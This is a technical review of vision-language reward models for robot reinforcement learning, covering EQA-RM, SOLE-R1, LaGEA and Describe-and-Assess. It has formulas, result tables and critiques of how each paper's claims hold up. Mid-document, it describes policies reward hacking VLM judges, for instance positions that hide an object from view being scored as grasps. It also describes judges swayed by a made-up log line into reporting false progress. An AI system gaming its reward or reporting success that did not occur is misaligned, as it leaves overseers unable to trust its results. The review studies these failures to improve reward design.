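Written critiques have a practical benefit: an engineer can ask for several and combine their scores. If the model picks its words with some randomness, it writes a different critique each time and may reach a different score. Suppose the label is 7 and five critiques end in scores of 4, 8, 6, 9 and 7. The average is 6.8, whereas a single critique might have given 4. Chen and colleagues combined scores by averaging or by majority vote.

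This removes only some kinds of error. Suppose every critique of an example shares an error b, perhaps because the five frames don't show the backpack, and each adds an independent random error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of K scores is then

b² + σ²/K.

More critiques shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

With 32 critiques per example instead of one, accuracy, the share of scores within two points of the label, rose from 42.5% to 61.9%. The root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, fell only from 2.95 to 2.73 points. About 85% of the squared error remained, so most of it was probably shared across the critiques. Accuracy may have improved much more than RMSE because many scores had been just outside the two-point limit. Extra critiques didn't raise the accuracy of the untrained Qwen model,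 so this benefit depended on the training.

| Model | Scores within 2 points | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, before training | 33.1% | 4.00 |
| VisualPRM | 38.7% | 3.49 |
| RoVRM | 39.2% | 3.25 |
| EQA-RM, one critique | 42.5% | 2.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 56.0% | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 6.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.8% | 4.34 |
| EQA-RM, 32 critiques | 61.9% | 2.73 |

RoVRM and VisualPRM are image reward models that were not trained on this task. The comparison does not include 32-critique results for the three commercial models, which date from 2024 and 2025, so EQA-RM achieved its narrow lead in accuracy with more computation.

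At least one of the published RMSE values can't be right as defined. On the HM3D examples, 60.2% of GPT-4o's scores are within two points, and its RMSE is 6.85. On a scale from 0 to 10, the RMSE could not exceed about 6.5 even if every other score were wrong by the full ten points. GPT-4o may have produced some scores outside the scale.

The results by question type are less encouraging for robotics, because a critic for a robot arm has to judge the state of objects, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. On questions about an object's state, such as whether a door is open, EQA-RM scored 37.2% with 32 critiques, compared with 51.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With one critique, it scored 22.0%, down from 29.9% before training.

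EQA-RM does reach 61.9% accuracy from 700 training samples, as the paper claims, but only when it writes 32 critiques for each example. Those samples are labels for training the critic. The paper doesn't show how many attempts a robot would need, because Chen and colleagues didn't train any policy with EQA-RM. They leave that to future work, along with checking whether the critiques are faithful to the videos.

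### SOLE-R1: a number every second

*SOLE-R1* did train policies, with its scores as their only reward. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to follow a robot's attempt as it unfolds. At each step, the model receives the goal in words, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate of progress. It first writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in text) about what has changed since the last step, whether the change helped, and what the robot needs to do next. Then it outputs a whole number p from −100 to 100.

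The reward is that number, cut off at some limit c and scaled by a constant ψ:

r_t = ψ · clip(p_t, −c, c).

Unlike the rewards in the previous section, which are based on changes in progress, this one is based on the level of progress. Schroeder and colleagues also tried a reward based on changes, but found that the level was good enough. On their real robot, every attempt lasted 20 steps, so an arm that finished early kept receiving the highest reward until the end. Hovering just short of the goal therefore earned no more reward than finishing.

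Other models from 2026 write their reasons in a stricter format. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026) describes PRIMO R1, which writes out a plan, checks which steps the video confirms and divides the number of confirmed steps by the total. The model in *PROGRESSLM* (2026) finds the most similar step in a demonstration, then estimates progress from there. Both formats make it easier to trace a wrong number to the reasoning step that caused it.

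### Where SOLE-R1's reasons came from

Schroeder and colleagues generated 1.2 million reasoning traces from 41,000 videos, some simulated and some real. For the simulated ones, they took successful demonstrations and inserted random actions at various points. After the disruption, the attempt either ended in failure or returned to the demonstrated path. The simulator supplies exact positions, so they could calculate progress from two distances:

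y = (1 − β) · (gripper to object) + β · (object to goal),

where β sets the weight of each distance for a given task. They then rescaled y so that its largest value became 0 and its smallest became 1.

Suppose the gripper starts 30 cm from a cup that has to move 20 cm, and β is 0.5. At the start, y is 25. When the gripper reaches the cup, y is 10 and progress is 0.6. If a random action then knocks the gripper 10 cm away, y rises to 15 and progress falls to 0.4. A template turns these changes into sentences, for example that the gripper moved closer while the object stayed still, and VLMs then reword them for variety.

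The real videos had no such measurements, so Schroeder and colleagues assumed that progress rose steadily with time, and played some segments backwards to create setbacks. They gave a VLM the frames and the progress value and had it write reasoning to match. This kept the VLM from describing a reversed segment as a success, but it also meant that the reasoning had to fit a number that was already fixed. If the arm paused during a demonstration, the VLM still had to explain why the task was advancing.

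The traces made up about 30% of the examples in the first training stage, in which the model learned to reproduce text and numbers. The rest were general exercises in spatial reasoning, spotting differences between images, and planning. This stage puts little weight on the progress estimate, which is only a few tokens at the end of a long answer. A second stage therefore used GRPO with a reward that a program could check:

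r_acc = α · exp(−|p̂ − p| / τ),

where p̂ is the model's estimate, p is the correct progress, and α and τ are constants. The reward drops fastest right next to the correct value, so even small errors matter, whereas EQA-RM's accuracy reward barely registers them. A smaller reward covers the format. As with EQA-RM, no part of the reward checks whether the written reasoning is true. Policies trained with the two-stage model had higher success rates than policies trained with a version that had only the first stage.

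### Learning 40 tasks from random motion

In the tests, each policy began with random actions and had no demonstrations, success labels or other rewards. It saw two camera views and the position of the arm, and learned through a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The 40 tasks included lifting a cube, opening a drawer, pressing a coffee machine button and turning off a stove. Six ran on a real arm and the rest in four simulators. An attempt counted as a success if it met the goal at any moment, even if the robot lifted a can briefly and dropped it.

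Policies trained with SOLE-R1's rewards reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for rewards from GPT-5 and 5 for rewards from Google's Gemini models. Schroeder and colleagues also tested reward models that give scores without writing reasons, including VLAC, TOPReward, RoboReward and Robometer. Policies trained with these had almost no success outside Meta-World, where policies trained with Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40% on four tasks. Schroeder and colleagues noted in a February 2026 draft that ReWiND had an advantage there because its training included hundreds of Meta-World demonstrations.

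These results are consistent with the large gains from numeric rewards in the previous section. Those robots started from pretrained policies or human demonstrations, so they succeeded fairly often from the beginning. A policy that moves at random almost never succeeds, so its reward model has to detect very small steps in the right direction. SOLE-R1 also had different training data, which included realistic failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasons.

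None of the videos that taught SOLE-R1 to estimate progress came from the test simulators, although its planning exercises included examples from one of them, LIBERO. Some test tasks, such as sliding a puck into a net, were very different from the types of task in those videos. Others, such as opening and closing drawers and picking up objects, were of types that appeared in the videos, but in other scenes and often with other robots. Versions trained on more types of task solved more of the test tasks.

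Learning on the real arm was fairly quick. The system carried out about 1,500 actions an hour, and Schroeder and colleagues stopped SOLE-R1's runs after two hours. At 20 actions per attempt, that is about 150 attempts per task, with someone resetting the scene by hand.

SOLE-R1 was less useful for steering a robot that already had skills. SmolVLA, a small pretrained VLA, received ambiguous instructions in a cluttered scene, and SOLE-R1's rewards had to guide it towards one goal. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while a sparse reward achieved nothing in the same setting.

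The evidence from recorded videos is mixed. SOLE-R1 put frames in order more accurately than GVL on most of the 50 datasets tested. On one of them, Bridge, its VOC was 0.70 and GVL's was 0.48. But Bridge was also one of SOLE-R1's training sources, and VOC is a poor guide to how well a reward model handles failures. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) also report in *D&A* that SOLE-R1 scored below a later method that needs no robot-specific training.

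### How policies fooled the reward models

Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success to find out why policies failed. Perceived success is the highest progress the reward model credited to the final policy, averaged over attempts. True success comes from the simulator or measurements on the real arm. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has learned to hack the reward. If both are low, the rewards were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

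Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were reward hacking. These models sometimes judged that a gripper had lifted an object when it was only blocking the view of it, or had grasped an object when it was only near it. The policies found such positions by trial and error and kept returning to them because those positions received high rewards. With SOLE-R1, most failed policies also had low perceived success.

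Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by the main error in the reward model's judgement:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Gave credit for appearance, such as a hand near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
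| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

SOLE-R1 mostly made the opposite error and overlooked real progress. If a latch opened between two frames or the gripper hid the point of contact, its progress estimate stayed low. The robot might then hover beside an object or tap a handle repeatedly, with no sign that one attempt was better than another. This is safer than rewarding a false success, but the robot still doesn't learn the task.

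GPT-5 and Gemini also wrote reasons before every score. Their prompts asked for at most a few sentences about what had changed since the previous frame. Schroeder and colleagues tried several combinations of camera views and past frames and used the one that worked best for these models. So writing reasons is not enough to prevent reward hacking. If the model misperceives the image, it can fluently describe a grasp that never happened and then give it a high score.

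### Did the written reasons make a difference?

SOLE-R1's ablations come closer than EQA-RM's to showing whether writing reasons first helps. Schroeder and colleagues trained a version that estimated progress without first writing any reasoning, keeping the same base model, computing budget and reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained with this version did worse across the tasks. Its estimates stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped late, often missing small but important events such as the fingers closing on an object. Schroeder and colleagues plot the drop in success but don't state its size.

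Removing the reasoning from SOLE-R1 mainly caused more failures from weak rewards. Reward hacking increased when the training data lacked either the general exercises in spatial reasoning or the videos with random actions inserted. Removing those videos left only successful attempts and partly reversed copies of them. SOLE-R1's resistance to hacking therefore seems to come mostly from having seen realistic failures and from better visual understanding. The written reasons seem to have made its rewards more sensitive to small steps.

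Even so, this ablation doesn't isolate what the words contribute. It removes them from both training on robot progress and scoring, but keeps the model's general exercises, many of which contain written reasoning. Learning to describe contacts and movements may have taught the model to detect them, which is the explanation Schroeder and colleagues favour. Or writing may help during scoring by allowing more computation before the model gives a score. One test would be to train a model on the reasoning and then make it answer immediately. Another would be to replace its reasoning with text written for a different video and see whether the score changes.

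*ARS* (2026) includes a test that changes only what happens at scoring time. Its reward system uses a VLM to record events and evidence from a video, then produces a progress curve that determines which parts of a dataset a policy should learn from. Turning on the VLM's free-form thinking raised the policy's success on long simulated tasks from 55.4% to 57.9%, and the share of data kept from 62.0% to 66.9%. The small gain suggests that a long chain of thought adds little once a system already keeps organised notes. But the notes are partly in words, so the test doesn't compare scoring with words to scoring without them.

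Writing the reasons also takes time. SOLE-R1 needed about one second per frame on a high-end graphics processor, more than ten times as long as VLAC takes to return a number. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took eight to nine seconds per frame through their public interfaces, so some real-robot experiments took five hours. SOLE-R1 can't score the frames of an attempt in parallel, because each estimate depends on the one before. Schroeder and colleagues left out the previous estimate in 30% of training examples to keep an early mistake from affecting the rest of the attempt.

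The policy never received SOLE-R1's reasoning. An engineer can read the text to investigate a strange score, but the robot learns from camera images, the position of its arm and one number per step. The text might not have helped the robot much when it missed a cup, because the templates behind the simulated traces describe whether the gripper came closer to the object, not whether it was too far left or right. The reasoning also names the next subgoal, such as grasping the cup, but not which way to move.

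## LaGEA: a written critique converted into a reward

LaGEA (Language Guided Embodied Agents) calculates the reward from the written text itself, whereas SOLE-R1 doesn't use its written reasons after it outputs a number. In *LAGEA*, Chowdhury, Akter and colleagues (2025) had a small VLM write a critique of each attempt by a simulated robot arm. They converted the critique into a list of numbers and rewarded the arm when its camera images came to match that list more closely. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

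LaGEA extends FuRL, an earlier method that rewards a robot arm when the camera image matches the instruction and resembles a picture of the goal. FuRL uses no written feedback, so it is the best baseline for judging what the critiques add.

### From a failed attempt to a vector

Suppose the arm has to press a button from above, but it comes in from the side and the gripper slides off. After the attempt, LaGEA gives a few frames of the video to Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. The prompt also contains the instruction, a list of error types, one example of a success and one of a failure, and a short history of recent attempts.

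The VLM has to fill in a fixed form. It states whether the attempt succeeded, picks a main error and explains it in one sentence, and can add secondary errors. It also lists the important frames, suggests a fix, gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and writes a one-sentence summary. There are five error codes:

- The arm handled the wrong object.
- It approached from the wrong direction.
- It failed to get a stable grasp.
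- It used too little force.
- It drifted away from the goal.

In the published example of the missed button, the critique lists wrong direction as the main error and suggests starting directly above the button and pressing straight down. A progress score can't supply this kind of directional feedback. If the VLM's output doesn't follow the required format, the system prompts it again.

Chowdhury and colleagues constrained the text because small VLMs are inconsistent. The models often gave different explanations, some of them invented, for two renderings of the same attempt that looked only slightly different. This matters more in LaGEA than in a report for a person, because the reward depends on the wording and can change even if the arm moved in the same way.

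The form makes the critiques more uniform but doesn't ensure that they're accurate. In one published example, the arm successfully presses a button, which doesn't involve a grasp, but according to the form the gripper "successfully grasped the button". That form has the code "good_grasp", as does the published example of a successful door opening, which also describes the door as part of a black block.

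GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then turns the text into a vector of 768 numbers. Critiques with similar wording should get similar vectors. The whole attempt gets one vector, so at this point nothing links the critique to the moment when the gripper slipped.

### Connecting the critique to the images

A vector from GPT-2 can't be compared directly with a camera image. LaGEA encodes each image with LIV, a reward model for robotics that was pretrained on large datasets, and then trains small networks called projections. These map images, instructions and critiques into a shared space, where every vector has length 1. The system can then measure how well the image at step t matches the critique:

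ψ_t = ⟨z_t, z_f⟩,

where z_t is the projected image, z_f is the projected critique and the brackets stand for the dot product. For vectors of length 1, this runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

The projections learn from the simulator's success labels. Training raises ψ_t for steps the simulator marks as successful and lowers it for all others. A second training term makes the critique of a successful step match its own image better than other images in the batch. So besides the written critique, LaGEA needs a reliable success signal and a picture of the goal.

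This training gives the projections little chance to learn what the advice means. Advice such as "approach from directly above" appears in the critique of a failed attempt, and training pushes that critique away from the images of the failure. Training pulls an image towards a critique only when the attempt succeeded, and that critique contains no suggested fix. Training therefore never pairs the advice with an image of the arm following it. The pretrained encoders may supply some of the connection, but moving towards the critique could largely mean moving away from images that look like failure.

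Chowdhury and colleagues also plotted the gap between ψ for successful and unsuccessful steps. The gap began to grow after about 500,000 training steps, and the arm's success rate rose with it. They read this as evidence that better alignment caused the success. But the success could just as well have caused the better alignment, since the projections have no positive examples until the arm starts to succeed.

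To decide which moments matter most, LaGEA looks for key frames. It doesn't use the frame numbers that the VLM put on the form. Instead, it measures the similarity s_t between each image and the picture of the goal, the change v_t in that similarity since the last step, and the change a_t in v_t. Each frame gets a score:

p_t = ω_s [norm(s_t)]₊ + ω_v norm(|v_t|) + ω_a norm(|a_t|),

where norm rescales each quantity relative to the rest of the attempt, [ ]₊ replaces negative values with 0, and the three weights ω add up to 1. The score is high when the scene is close to the goal, or when the similarity changes quickly or turns around. In the example, the moment when the gripper slides off the button would probably score highly.

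The system keeps the first and last frames as key frames, along with the highest-scoring frames that aren't too close together. Each step then gets a weight w_t that is largest at a key frame, falls off on either side to a small minimum, and averages 1 over the attempt. The system uses only the images to determine when the error happened, and the text describes the error itself.

### Calculating the reward for one step

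LaGEA has one reward for approaching the goal and another for approaching the critique. The first starts from a goal score that averages two similarities:

φ_t = ½ [tanh(⟨z_t, z_y⟩ / 2τ_g) + tanh(⟨z_t, z_g⟩ / 2τ_g)],

where z_y is the projected instruction and z_g the projected picture of the goal. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the temperature τ_g sets how quickly it approaches those limits. The two rewards depend on how φ and ψ change from one step to the next:

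r_goal = tanh((γφ_(t+1) − φ_t) / τ_g)

r_feedback = w_t · tanh((γψ_(t+1) − ψ_t) / τ_f).

Here γ is the discount and τ_f is a second temperature. As with the progress rewards described earlier, using changes means that the arm can't collect reward by staying in a promising position. The system then mixes the two rewards:

r_mix = (1 − α) r_goal + α r_feedback.

The mixture weight α is a constant multiplied by ½(1 + ⟨z_y, z_f⟩) and kept within fixed limits, so the critique counts for more when its vector is close to the instruction's. This protects only weakly against false critiques, because a critique can be about the right task and still name the wrong error. The formula does not use the confidence that the VLM enters on the form.

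Finally, LaGEA adds the mixed reward to the task reward, which is −1 until the arm succeeds and +1 when it does:

r = r_task + m · ρ · r_mix.

The mask m is 1 if the task reward is −1 and 0 otherwise, so only unsuccessful steps get any shaping. The coefficient ρ fades as the arm improves:

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P).

P is an estimate of the arm's competence, from 0 to 1. It is the larger of a running average of the success rate and the square of the share of recent steps with a positive goal reward.

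Suppose that the arm lifts its gripper above the button and ψ rises from 0.20 to 0.35. With a discount of 0.99, a temperature of 0.5 and a key-frame weight of 1.5, the feedback reward is

1.5 × tanh((0.99 × 0.35 − 0.20) / 0.5) = 1.5 × tanh(0.293) ≈ 0.43.

If the goal reward is 0.10 and α is 0.3, the mixed reward is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.43 ≈ 0.20. With ρ at 0.5, this adds 0.10 to the task reward of −1, so the arm receives about −0.90.

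That number goes to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that seeks high reward while keeping the robot's actions varied. SAC learns from stored attempts, so one critique can influence many updates. But unlike RoboThink's policy, which takes written corrections as input, this policy never receives the critique's text. It learns that lifting the gripper was slightly better than an action that changed nothing. A critique with different advice would have led to the same −0.90 if it had produced the same similarities.

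*Embodied Agents in Simulated Environments*, a project page by first author Chowdhury, describes feeding the language feedback to the policy together with its visual observations. In the published method, however, the feedback affects the policy only through the reward.

### Can the added reward change the best behaviour?

Any extra reward carries a risk of reward hacking. *MVR*, which presents another way of turning video into reward, warns that simply adding a VLM's scores to a task reward may change which policy is optimal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. It starts with a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

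F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted rewards add up to

F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this to give a short proof of the theorem. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, and in an endless task the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero if the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

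For tasks that end, the theorem needs a further condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the usual way to meet it is to set the potential of every final state to zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows a similar result for the action values that SAC learns, which also give credit for varied behaviour. Potential-based shaping lowers all of these values in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so using SAC doesn't by itself put LaGEA outside the theorem.

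The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If a shaping reward can't be written as a difference of potentials, it makes the wrong policies optimal in some environment with some task reward. It may still be harmless on a particular task, but there is no guarantee.

LaGEA starts from differences of the form the theorem requires. It then applies tanh, which shrinks large changes more than small ones, so a rise and an equal fall may no longer cancel. Suppose the match with the critique rises by 0.6 in three equal steps and then drops by 0.6 in one. With a temperature of 0.5, and ignoring discounting and key-frame weights, the three steps add 3 × tanh(0.4) = 1.14 to the reward, while the drop subtracts tanh(1.2) = 0.83. The arm would gain 0.31 on every loop by approaching slowly and backing away quickly, whereas it would gain nothing from the unaltered differences.

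The key-frame weights cause a similar problem. If the match rises at a step with a weight of 1.5 and falls by the same amount at a step with a weight of 0.7, the arm receives a net positive reward even though the match has not improved overall.

The failure-only mask removes a negative reward that the theorem relies on. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, then 0.4, then 0.7, and then 0 at success, as the rule for final states requires. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.7, which add up to zero. LaGEA applies no shaping to the successful step, so the −0.7 is left out and the arm receives a total of +0.7. An equally quick route through states with lower potential would receive less.

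Even without the tanh, the weights and the mask, there would be another problem. The VLM writes its critique after the attempt, so ψ at the first step depends on what the arm did later. The leftover term −ψ_0 therefore varies with the arm's behaviour, even if the starting image is always the same. Bahrpeyma describes an extension of the theorem to potentials that change during training, but each potential must be known when the robot makes the corresponding decision.

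Fading the reward to zero could restore the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that reduces an arbitrary shaping reward during training so that the original optimum holds by the end. In LaGEA, ρ has a minimum above zero, so some shaping remains.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover LaGEA, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say only that rewarding changes avoids over-rewarding states in which nothing happens. Shaping might make a slow route look better than a quick one, but no single unsuccessful step can be rewarded as much as a successful one. With the numbers from the worked example, the mixed reward can't exceed 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15, so an unsuccessful step can't receive more than about −0.42, against +1 for a successful one. (The paper puts the limit for the mixed reward at 1, which overlooks key-frame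 weights above 1.)

### How much LaGEA improved on FuRL

The main tests used ten Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer, pushing a puck and inserting a peg. In one version, the goal was always in the same place but the policy wasn't told where. In the other, the goal moved between attempts and the policy could observe it. Each result is an average over five training runs with different random seeds. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested LaGEA on Fetch, a set of four simulated tasks in which an arm reaches for a point, pushes a box, slides a puck, or picks and places a box.

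| Tasks | Best baseline | LaGEA | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, fixed goal | 76.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 points | 5.3% |
| Meta-World, random goal | 64.6% | 70.4% | 5.8 points | 9.0% |
| Fetch | 44.2% | 51.7% | 7.5 points | 17% |

The percentages that the paper highlights are all relative gains, although its text calls the 17% an absolute one.

The best baseline on Meta-World was FuRL. SAC with only the sparse task reward reached 37.0% on fixed goals and 49.8% on random goals. On fixed goals, FuRL's image-based reward added 39 points to that, and LaGEA added another 4. On random goals, the gains were about 15 and 6 points. The critiques and LaGEA's other changes together added much less than FuRL's dense numeric reward.

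The gain on fixed goals comes from two tasks, opening a drawer and pushing a puck, where success rose from 80% to 100% on each. FuRL's and LaGEA's results on all ten tasks are multiples of 20%, which suggests that each of the five runs per task was scored as either a complete success or a failure. If so, the whole difference comes from two runs out of 50. More than half of the gain on random goals comes from pressing a button, where success rose from 64% to 96%. FuRL's results on that task varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

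LaGEA rarely succeeded on the hardest tasks, where a written explanation should be most valuable. It never inserted the peg, and it picked up and placed the puck in 0% of attempts with fixed goals and 4% with random ones. This fits the way the projections learn, since LaGEA has no positive examples with which to connect critiques and images if the arm never succeeds.

LaGEA usually needed fewer robot steps than FuRL to learn a task, but it hardly saved any time because the VLM has to write a critique after every attempt. Over nine task settings with three seeds each, training took an average of 92 minutes for LaGEA and 95 for FuRL. LaGEA was faster in six of the nine settings, but on the button task with a fixed goal it took 162 minutes, compared with 100 for FuRL.

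### Removing or weakening the feedback

The ablations cover three tasks with random goals (pressing the button, opening the drawer and opening the door) and three with fixed goals (pushing the puck and opening the drawer and the door). Each result is an average over three seeds. Here the button press stands apart from the average of the other five tasks, because it behaved very differently:

| Version | Button press | Other five tasks |
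|---|---|---|
| Full LaGEA | 93% | 100% |
| Free-form critiques instead of the form | 10% | 93% |
| No learned alignment between critiques and images | 20% | 100% |
| Equal weight for every step instead of key frames | 30% | 95% |
| Reward for the level of similarity instead of its change | 30% | 89% |
| Fixed ρ instead of a fading one | 13% | 93% |
| No shaping reward | 33% | 20% |

The last row shows that the shaping reward as a whole matters a great deal, but this version removes both the goal reward and the feedback reward, so it doesn't show whether the critiques matter.

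Average success across the six tasks was 98.9% with the fixed form and 78.9% with free text. The button press accounts for more than two thirds of that difference, and pushing the puck for most of the rest. On the other four tasks, free text did almost as well as the form. Consistent wording may still be important when a task is hard, but the result depends mostly on three runs of one task, which is weak support for a general rule.

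Removing the alignment training had no effect on the other five tasks, where the arm still succeeded every time. That version compares critiques and images using only the pretrained encoders, which had never learned to relate GPT-2's vectors to robot images, so the comparison should contain little information about the critique. The goal reward was probably enough for these tasks. Key frames also look less important in the averages than in the paper's main illustration, a plot of drawer opening. Training without key frames fails completely in that plot, but it succeeded 77% of the time over three seeds.

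According to a figure caption, removing only the feedback reward caused a significant drop, but the tables don't include that version. The 19% advantage reported in the text over the best ablation in the same figure matches the gap between full LaGEA (98.9%) and the version with a fixed ρ (80.0%). The tables also don't include a version with critiques taken from other attempts, which would have made the words uninformative while keeping the rest of the system intact.

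The closest substitute is a test in which Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the VLM that writes the critiques. It covered five tasks with random goals. FuRL's and SAC's averages for the same tasks, taken from the main results, show how LaGEA compares with systems that use no critiques:

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| LaGEA with Qwen-2.5-VL-3B | 80.0% |
| FuRL, no critiques | 69.2% |
| LaGEA with InternVL2 | 68.0% |
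| LaGEA with OpenQwen2VL | 66.7% |
| LaGEA with SmolVLM2 | 56.0% |
| SAC, task reward only | 42.4% |

Chowdhury and colleagues write that every combination did better than FuRL, but LaGEA did slightly or clearly worse with three of the four VLMs. With SmolVLM2, the arm opened the door in only 57% of attempts, compared with 96% for FuRL. The LaGEA figures come from three seeds and the others from five, so small differences mean little. Still, the SmolVLM2 result suggests that unhelpful critiques can cancel much of the benefit of a good numeric reward, even though LaGEA limits their influence at each step.

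Changing the model that encodes the text had a smaller effect. With LIV, BGE or MPNet in place of GPT-2, average success on the same five tasks was between 70.7% and 72.7%, only just above FuRL. BGE and MPNet are better suited than GPT-2 to comparing the meanings of sentences, so they should do at least as well if the reward depends mainly on the critique's meaning. GPT-2's lead came almost entirely from the button-press task.

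## D and A: describing the robot's behaviour before judging it

One of LaGEA's critiques described a gripper as grasping a button that it had only pressed. A VLM given the task in advance can easily describe the expected action instead of the real one. Describe and Assess (D&A), which Memmel and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to prevent this by having a VLM describe the video before it is given the task. The method uses only prompts and needs no training. It can also produce written advice, which the researchers gave to a robot planner to test directly whether words help more than a plain success signal.

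### Seeing what the instruction suggests

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already expects. For example, Memmel and colleagues showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward progress at unfolding the shirt. The model rewarded changes in the pixels, so the robot earned credit for doing the opposite of the task.

They blame two common designs for this kind of error. Some methods assume that the attempt succeeded. Others, such as GVL, judge the frames of a video relative to one another, so the furthest point of a failed attempt can look like the end of a successful one. Strong models given a plain prompt instead tended to score attempts as either successes or failures, with little credit for getting halfway.

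Other studies have found errors in the same direction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, concludes that learned judges tend to accept failures as successes in the studies that report the direction of errors. In one simulator, a VLM accepted 61 of 101 failed runs.

A sentence placed next to the video can also change a model's verdict. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed VLMs short clips in which a robot was losing progress. They used only clips that the model judged correctly both forwards and backwards, then added a made-up log line with the claim that the robot was advancing the task. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 32 of 91 correct verdicts with this line and none with a neutral one. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 16 of 95 with the false line and 7 with the neutral one. These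 results show that strong models can favour text over images that they would otherwise have read correctly. They don't directly measure the bias that D&A addresses, because a task instruction contains no claim that the robot succeeded.

### From a video to a score and advice

D&A starts by having the VLM list the objects in the scene. The VLM then describes the video frame by frame, using a prompt that includes the object list but not the task. Memmel and colleagues tell it to report how the robot moves and how far the robot is from each object, without judging what the robot is trying to do. They also warn it that the robot is imperfect and may do things that make no sense.

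The assessment uses a separate prompt, which contains the task and the descriptions but not the video. The model first writes a success criterion describing exactly what the scene would look like if the robot had finished. It then compares each moment with that criterion and gives it a percentage, which can fall as well as rise. In the shirt example, the descriptions would record a sleeve moving inwards, and the model would compare that with a shirt lying flat.

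Several rules make the assessor less likely to report success when there was none. It may not rename an object in the descriptions to match the task, or accept a different object that could serve the same purpose. If all the required objects are missing, every moment gets 0%. Before answering, the assessor must reconsider whether the robot finished.

With a longer version of the prompt, the critic also describes what went wrong and what the robot should have done differently. In one published example, the robot had to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee beans but stopped at 14.8. Its progress score levelled off at 92%, which is roughly 14.8 divided by 16. The critic advised it to keep tilting the bowl until the scale showed 16.0 grams. In another example, a robot touched a light switch without flipping it. The score rose to 30% and later returned to 0, and the critic advised using enough force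 or the correct motion to flip the switch. This advice is less specific than the coffee advice because the robot still has to work out which motion is correct.

Hiding the instruction from a critic predates D&A. *Integrating LMM Planners and 3D Skill Policies for Generalizable Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot whose planner was easily misled by human instructions, such as a request to open a drawer that was already open. A critic that wasn't given the instruction could correct the planner using the camera images. But a critic that is never given the task can't measure progress towards it, so D&A reveals the task once the description is complete.

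### What each step contributes

Memmel and colleagues tested the steps separately with Gemini 3.7 Flash on RBM-EVAL-OOD, a collection of successful, partly successful and failed attempts from the developers of Robometer. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that the final scores put in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

| How the model scores the video | No success criterion | Written success criterion |
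|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| After describing it, without an object list | 0.343 | 0.457 |
| After describing it, with an object list | 0.546 | 0.626 |

Describing the video first made the results worse unless the model also had a list of objects. Without the list, the descriptions left out objects that mattered to the task or didn't identify them clearly. Hiding the task makes these omissions more likely, because a model that hasn't been told the robot should pick up the red block may never mention that block.

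The full method improves on plain scoring by 0.140. If there are no ties, it orders about 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for plain scoring. The success criterion alone adds 0.075, slightly more than half of the gain. The paper's text gives larger gains that don't match the table, 0.26 for the full method and 0.18 for the criterion. Both would fit a baseline of about 0.37 or 0.38, so they may come from a different run.

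Differences of this size also appear when the method stays the same. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, lowering the thinking level from medium to low raised D&A's result from 0.517 to 0.609. Plain scoring with the same model at medium thinking reached 0.499. D&A did better than plain scoring with all four Gemini models in this comparison, which is more convincing than any single difference. The lower thinking level gave better results with three of the four, so D&A's gain over plain scoring doesn't seem to come from longer reasoning.

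Because no version in the ablation shows the model the task while it describes the video, the experiment can't separate the benefit of hiding the task from the benefit of working in two steps. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, made that comparison with still images. They paired each picture, chosen to contradict common sense, with a false sentence describing what people would normally expect. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of the questions correctly when it received the picture and the sentence together. It reached 63.7% when it described the picture before answering in a second step, with the false sentence visible throughout. Hiding the sentence during the description raised accuracy to 84.2%.

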